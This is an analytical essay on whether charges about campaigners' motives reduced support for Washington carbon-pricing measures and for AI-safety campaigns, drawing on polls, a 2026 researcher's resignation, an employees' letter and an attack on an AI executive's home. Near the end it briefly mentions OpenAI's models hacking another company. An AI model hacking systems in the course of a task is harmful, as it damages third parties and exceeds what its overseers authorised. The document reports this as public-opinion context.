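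The carbon-pricing measure I-732 divided the people who cared most about the climate. Johnson (2016) put the labour movement's case against it in *NO on I-732*, listing unions, communities of colour, most environmental organisations and both state parties among those that opposed it or declined to support it. Most of them, he explained, objected to how it priced carbon rather than to the price itself. E&E News' *Why are greens opposing a carbon tax?* reported that the Sierra Club stayed out because the measure's drafters had not involved labour and minority groups. The measure's effect on state finances was also disputed. Eos reported that legislative staff had calculated that the supposedly revenue-neutral measure could cost the state $675 million over four years.

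Money does not explain the measure's defeat well. Partway through the campaign, supporters had raised more than $1 million and the industry opposition $260,000, according to ThinkProgress. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Washington state's carbon tax initiative was defeated* put the yes vote at 42%, and the final count was just under 41%.

The organisers of Initiative 1631 did nearly everything the opposite way, Vox (2018) observed. They called the charge a fee, which would have started at $15 per metric ton of emissions and raised an estimated $2.3 billion in five years. The state would have spent the money on programmes to cut pollution instead of returning it in tax cuts. Environmental, labour and minority groups supported the initiative, as did Governor Inslee, Microsoft and Bill Gates, according to Scientific American.

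This time the oil industry fought hard. Supporters raised about $15 million. Opponents raised about $31 million, more than any earlier campaign against an initiative in the state. In early October half of voters were in favour and 14% were undecided, according to Crosscut's *Washington voters reject carbon fees for second time* (2018). In November the measure got 43.4% of the vote, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Initiative 1631, Carbon fee*.

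Associated Press (2018) reported that BP America and Phillips 66 were the leading donors to the No campaign, whose spokeswoman declared victory for "working families, consumers, small businesses and family farmers".

The broad measure therefore did less than three points better than the narrow one. That difference doesn't show how much the broader coalition helped, because too much else changed. If the No campaign's advertising lowered Initiative 1631's share of the vote by eight points, the coalition and the new design together raised it by about eleven. If the advertising had no effect, they raised it by less than three, and the difference between presidential and midterm voters could explain all of that. The coalition's effect is also hard to separate from the policy's, since many members joined because of how the state would spend the money.

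Both measures may also have failed for a reason unrelated to climate. Sightline Institute's *I-1631 Didn't Pass, but Neither Do Most of Voters' Tax or Fee* (2018) points out that voters in the region usually reject initiatives that impose taxes or fees. Still, the results are evidence against two confident predictions: that a revenue-neutral tax would win over conservatives, and that uniting the left would be enough to pass a measure.

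### Trust in climate scientists

Some critics say that the scientists whose work campaigners cite also have a hidden agenda. In November 2009, shortly before a United Nations climate summit, someone released more than a thousand emails from the University of East Anglia's climate research unit in Britain. Sceptics said the emails showed scientists manipulating data. Several inquiries found no fraud, although one criticised the scientists for not being open enough about their work.

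*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013), by Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues, used American surveys to study the effect of the Climategate emails. Trust in scientists and belief in global warming both fell between 2008 and 2010, partly because of the emails and partly because of a deep economic slump and a decline in news coverage of the climate. Trust fell mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values, and Americans still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming.

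Suspicion of climate scientists' motives was still common in 2016, when Pew Research Center asked Americans what influences climate research. About 36% thought that scientists' desire to advance their careers influenced it most of the time, while 32% thought the best available evidence did. Among conservative Republicans, 57% thought careers influenced the findings most of the time. People who already disliked climate policy may have been quicker to suspect the scientists, so the survey results don't establish that suspicion caused their opposition.

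More recent figures cover scientists in general. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023, then rose to 76% a year later. The pandemic probably had more to do with that fall than climate change did. Republicans' confidence fell much further than Democrats'.

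## Whether the charges have cost AI campaigns support

Critics have questioned AI campaigners' motives since 2023. Their accusations could have reduced support for the campaigns among the public, legislators or AI researchers. If so, members of the public who had heard an accusation would be less willing to support regulation than similar people who had not. A legislator might drop a bill or refuse to meet a campaign group, citing the group's donors. Researchers might still think AI is dangerous but stop signing campaigners' letters.

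### Public opinion since 2023

People in Britain and the United States have become more worried about AI, though not steadily. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) compares a June 2026 survey of 2,055 UK adults with figures from October 2023. In the United States, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats a question about AI's effect on daily life. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) gives the earlier results for that question. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, asks a similar one.

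| Opinion | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| AI has more risks than benefits (King's College London, UK) | 48% in October 2023, 52% in June 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University, US) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026, 53% in September 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup, US) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025, 39% in 2026 |

Concern about AI fell in Gallup's polling between 2023 and 2025. The simpler explanation is that people were getting used to chatbots, but the accusations by Andreessen and Weiss-Blatt, which were fairly new then, may have reassured some people. Concern rose again in 2026, although critics such as Sacks were still making the accusations.

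NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 57% thought the costs of AI outweighed its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite. In the same poll, 46% viewed AI negatively and 26% viewed it positively. Of the subjects in the poll, only Iran and the Democratic Party had worse net ratings, according to Fortune (2026). In September NBC polled more than 7,000 adults, and 70% were more worried than excited about AI, according to KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026). The difference between 57% and 70% can't be read as a rise in concern, because the two polls asked different questions and sampled different groups.

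Support for a pause depends on what other options pollsters offer. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September 2026, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Later that month, Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Many people who prefer a pause to continued development apparently prefer a slowdown to either.

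Milder rules have overwhelming support. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. In October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). This is a kind of motive charge, because whoever starts a hoax knows it is false. If his supporters had accepted the charge, they should be less worried about AI than other people. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is consistent with this, finding that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.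 But Republicans may also be less worried because they trust Trump's judgement on technology or care more about competing with China. Even among 2024 Trump voters, slightly more wanted a pause (44%) than wanted companies to keep building (40%), according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

### Trust in the people who give the warnings

Most Americans distrust AI companies and suspect them of self-interest. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In May 2026, 78% told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were seeking more power for themselves by encouraging people to use AI.

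Yet about half of the people in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, and only 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In the terms of the river experiment, most people who had an opinion did not suspect a reporting bias. Someone can believe that an executive sincerely fears his own product and still not trust him to handle it safely.

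The 26% is the most direct measure of how many Americans believe the charge that extinction warnings are advertising. There is no earlier figure to compare it with, so it is unclear whether the charge was spreading. The poll was also taken a few days after a widely publicised resignation from Anthropic, when the warnings may have seemed unusually sincere. The question was about company leaders, and people might have answered differently about PauseAI, which sells no product.

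Scientists have a better reputation than companies. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide how superhuman AI develops, the most popular answers were international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. However, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that Democrats and Republicans differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, although AI itself was not a polarised issue.

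Distrust of companies may even help some campaigners. A voter who believes that Anthropic wants to manipulate regulation has a reason to want rules that Anthropic did not write. The same accusation could hurt Public First Action, which took Anthropic's money, without hurting PauseAI. Polls about "AI leaders" or "AI companies" cannot show whether the accusation affects the two groups differently.

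### Why people rejected the extinction statement in 2023

In a 2023 survey of Americans by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then recruited another 1,101 people online, asked them about the same statement, and had them explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and some explanations fitted more than one.

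| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

None of the themes concerned the statement's signatories. The rarest theme, AI's lack of a body, came from only two people, so the researchers would probably have created a category for the signatories' motives if more than a few people had written about them. The closest published example came from someone who thought "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies", which mocks their judgement rather than their honesty.

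This is good evidence that suspicion of motives was not a common reason for rejecting the statement at the time, but weaker evidence that suspicion had no influence. The researchers asked about the statement rather than its signatories, and many respondents may not have known that the heads of AI companies had signed it. People don't always know why they disagree with something, as Rethink Priorities acknowledges, and the survey came before most of the accusations.

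### Jacob Coxon and the employees' letter

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage of training a model. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Five days later his thread had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026).

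Colleagues still at Anthropic supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published an essay asking the leading American companies to slow down together. Musk and Altman endorsed the idea.

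Coxon's warning was a statement against interest. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his Anthropic shares to leave. After only four months at the company, he may have sacrificed less than a long-serving employee would have. But a post telling customers and regulators that his employer was irresponsible would be an odd publicity stunt.

The sacrifice does not explain why so many people paid attention, because other insiders had left their jobs and drawn much smaller audiences. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon with Jan Leike, whose similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma reached about a million when he left Anthropic in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril". Geoffrey Hinton, who was far better known, left Google in 2023 to speak freely.

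Lichtenberg thinks the timing was different. By September 2026 most Americans already opposed local data centres, so Coxon's audience was ready to think badly of AI companies. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible still. This can happen with true or false claims. The number of views therefore measures how far Coxon's warning spread, but is little evidence of how many people believed it or whether they should have.

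The July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, is a weaker example of insiders speaking against their interests. More than 1,100 employees had signed by September, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders. A slowdown would probably delay their companies' products and could lower the value of their shares. But the signatories asked the government for tools that would slow everyone, and none had to give anything up to sign. A leading company might gain if a slowdown stopped its rivals from catching up.

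The letter had the advantage of many signatories, though they worked for the same few companies, so their accounts were not fully independent. Yet Lichtenberg found that politicians responded faster to Coxon than to any earlier warning, including the letter.

No poll in September asked separately about Coxon, the signatories and the company heads, so nobody can say how much his resignation added to his credibility. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* says that when people who stay at AI companies warn about catastrophe while their employers spend hundreds of billions of dollars on faster development, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". Coxon could avoid the charge of hypocrisy by leaving. Hubinger, who stayed, was still open to it, although he could claim to know more than Coxon about Anthropic's plans for controlling its future systems.

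### Legislators and the 2026 elections

Members of Congress from both parties took Coxon's warning seriously. Axios quoted Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, as saying AI companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas who strongly supports competing with China on AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and wanted guardrails. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, renewed his push for a bipartisan AI "kill switch".

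None of the politicians dismissed the warning because of where Coxon had worked. But their remarks required little of them, and journalists were looking for people who were alarmed. The bill that two Republican senators and a Democrat were negotiating that month is better evidence, because negotiating a law takes work. If accusations of regulatory capture had made Republicans unwilling to work on the subject, those two would have had little reason to take part.

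Effective altruism's reputation shows some sign of damage. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley places effective altruists just to the right of the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren, while people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil". The official was probably exaggerating and did not name a legislator who had changed a vote, but the remark suggests that a group's connection with effective altruism can put off politicians for opposite reasons.

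Trump's opposition to a slowdown matters more than most legislators' doubts because he can veto a bill. He calls the warnings a hoax, but he also argues that China would gain an advantage if American companies slowed down. He could believe that about China even if he thought every campaigner was honest, so his opposition does not show that the charges about campaigners' motives persuaded him.

The 2026 elections tested the political effect of AI money only indirectly. Valerie Foushee won her North Carolina primary with help from safety donors, while Alex Bores lost his in New York after heavy spending on both sides. In November, most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost.

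Money from AI donors therefore did not guarantee victory or defeat. Most of the advertisements were about subjects other than AI, so voters had little chance to judge the donors' motives. The Republican losses are especially hard to interpret because Democrats did well generally that year, winning both houses of Congress. To show that an accusation about motives lost a candidate votes, researchers would need to find a contest where an opponent made AI money a main issue, and compare voters who had heard the accusation with similar voters who had not.

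### AI researchers

Researchers can judge warnings about AI on their merits better than voters can, so accusations about motives should affect them less. The employees' letter fits this expectation, because its signatories work with the people whom critics accuse of exaggerating and would have heard the accusations many times, but still signed. However, some of them joined their companies because they already feared advanced AI, and the letter gives no information about colleagues who declined to sign.

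Some of the suspicion comes from inside AI safety. In a 2024 survey, 17 prominent experts described the mistakes they thought their own community was making, and several complained that it was too insular. Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said an outsider would find it "difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations" when those motivations led people towards power. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, compared the situation to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

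These experts still believed in the risk. They were worried about how their colleagues' choices looked, and Filan also worried about whether the choices made sense. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), published just after the company's stock-market debut, reports that Anthropic has since lost some of its allies in the safety movement. Among people who already take extinction seriously, doubts about motives seem to damage trust in particular organisations more than they damage belief in the danger.

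The views of academics outside these circles would be more informative. A survey could ask the same researchers every year how likely they think a catastrophe is, and whether they would sign a campaign group's letter. If their estimates stayed the same while they became less willing to sign, suspicion of the group would be one plausible explanation.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over the previous two years. Within 48 hours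 police arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected with him, over a shooting at the house.

PauseAI condemned the attack and rejected violence and harassment of any kind, and other people in AI safety condemned it too. Some social media users with no obvious link to the movement celebrated it, and one asked where to donate to the suspect's bail fund.

The attack led to the claim that extinction warnings incite violence, on the reasoning that someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone may decide that burning down its offices is the lesser evil. This charge concerns the warnings' consequences rather than the campaigners' motives, but it could reduce their support in much the same way. Transformer accepts that the attack may have been foreseeable, because a small community had raised the alarm before building a broad movement that could direct people's anger into politics.

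Incitement means urging someone to attack, and a warning can influence a violent person without doing that. PauseAI's demand for a treaty or a law gives its members an alternative to violence. Transformer also compares AI with climate change, where decades of warnings about a threat to humanity have not led to the violence one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. The comparison is reassuring but imperfect, because AI development depends on a few well-known executives, while climate change has no such obvious targets.

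Some campaigners have used language much harder to defend. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, just over two weeks after hiring him. Recordings had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to go to the laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the companies down. The centre's quick response is some evidence that safety groups do not welcome such talk.

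The attack had no visible effect on opinion about AI. In Quinnipiac's polls, 55% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in March and 53% did in September, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the question was about AI, and people could have kept fearing it while losing sympathy for those who campaign against it.

### Rising concern and hidden losses

The same problem affects every poll that measures concern about AI. Suppose that 40% of people supported a pause at the start of a year, and that a hacking incident and a prominent resignation would have raised this to 55%. If accusations about campaigners' motives reduced support by seven points, it would end the year at 48%. A pollster would report an eight-point rise, and campaigners would conclude that the accusations had failed, although the accusations had cut the gain almost in half.

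The events of 2026 could easily have hidden any loss of support caused by the charges. OpenAI's models hacked another company, electricity bills rose and a researcher's resignation reached a huge audience. Most participants in Engagious's focus groups had not heard of the hacking incident beforehand, and once they had, they no longer regarded warnings about the future as fearmongering. A persuasive event can apparently undo some suspicion, but this doesn't show that people had no suspicion before it.

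Comparing people who have heard an accusation with people who haven't would not show whether it cost the campaigns support. Those who follow critics such as Sacks may have opposed regulation already, just as regular Fox News viewers may already have been more inclined to reject the Green New Deal. Accusations could also do harm that opinion polls would not record, such as discouraging a donor or volunteer, or persuading a union not to share a platform with a safety group.

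The polls limit how large some of the losses of support could be. In September 2026, only 14% of Americans did not support independent safety standards, including 9% who opposed them. Even if suspicion of campaigners had put all of them off, which is very unlikely, the accusations would have reduced support for the standards by no more than 14 points. Support for a pause was only 48% in that month's Politico poll and 30% in Quinnipiac's, so the accusations could have reduced it far more.
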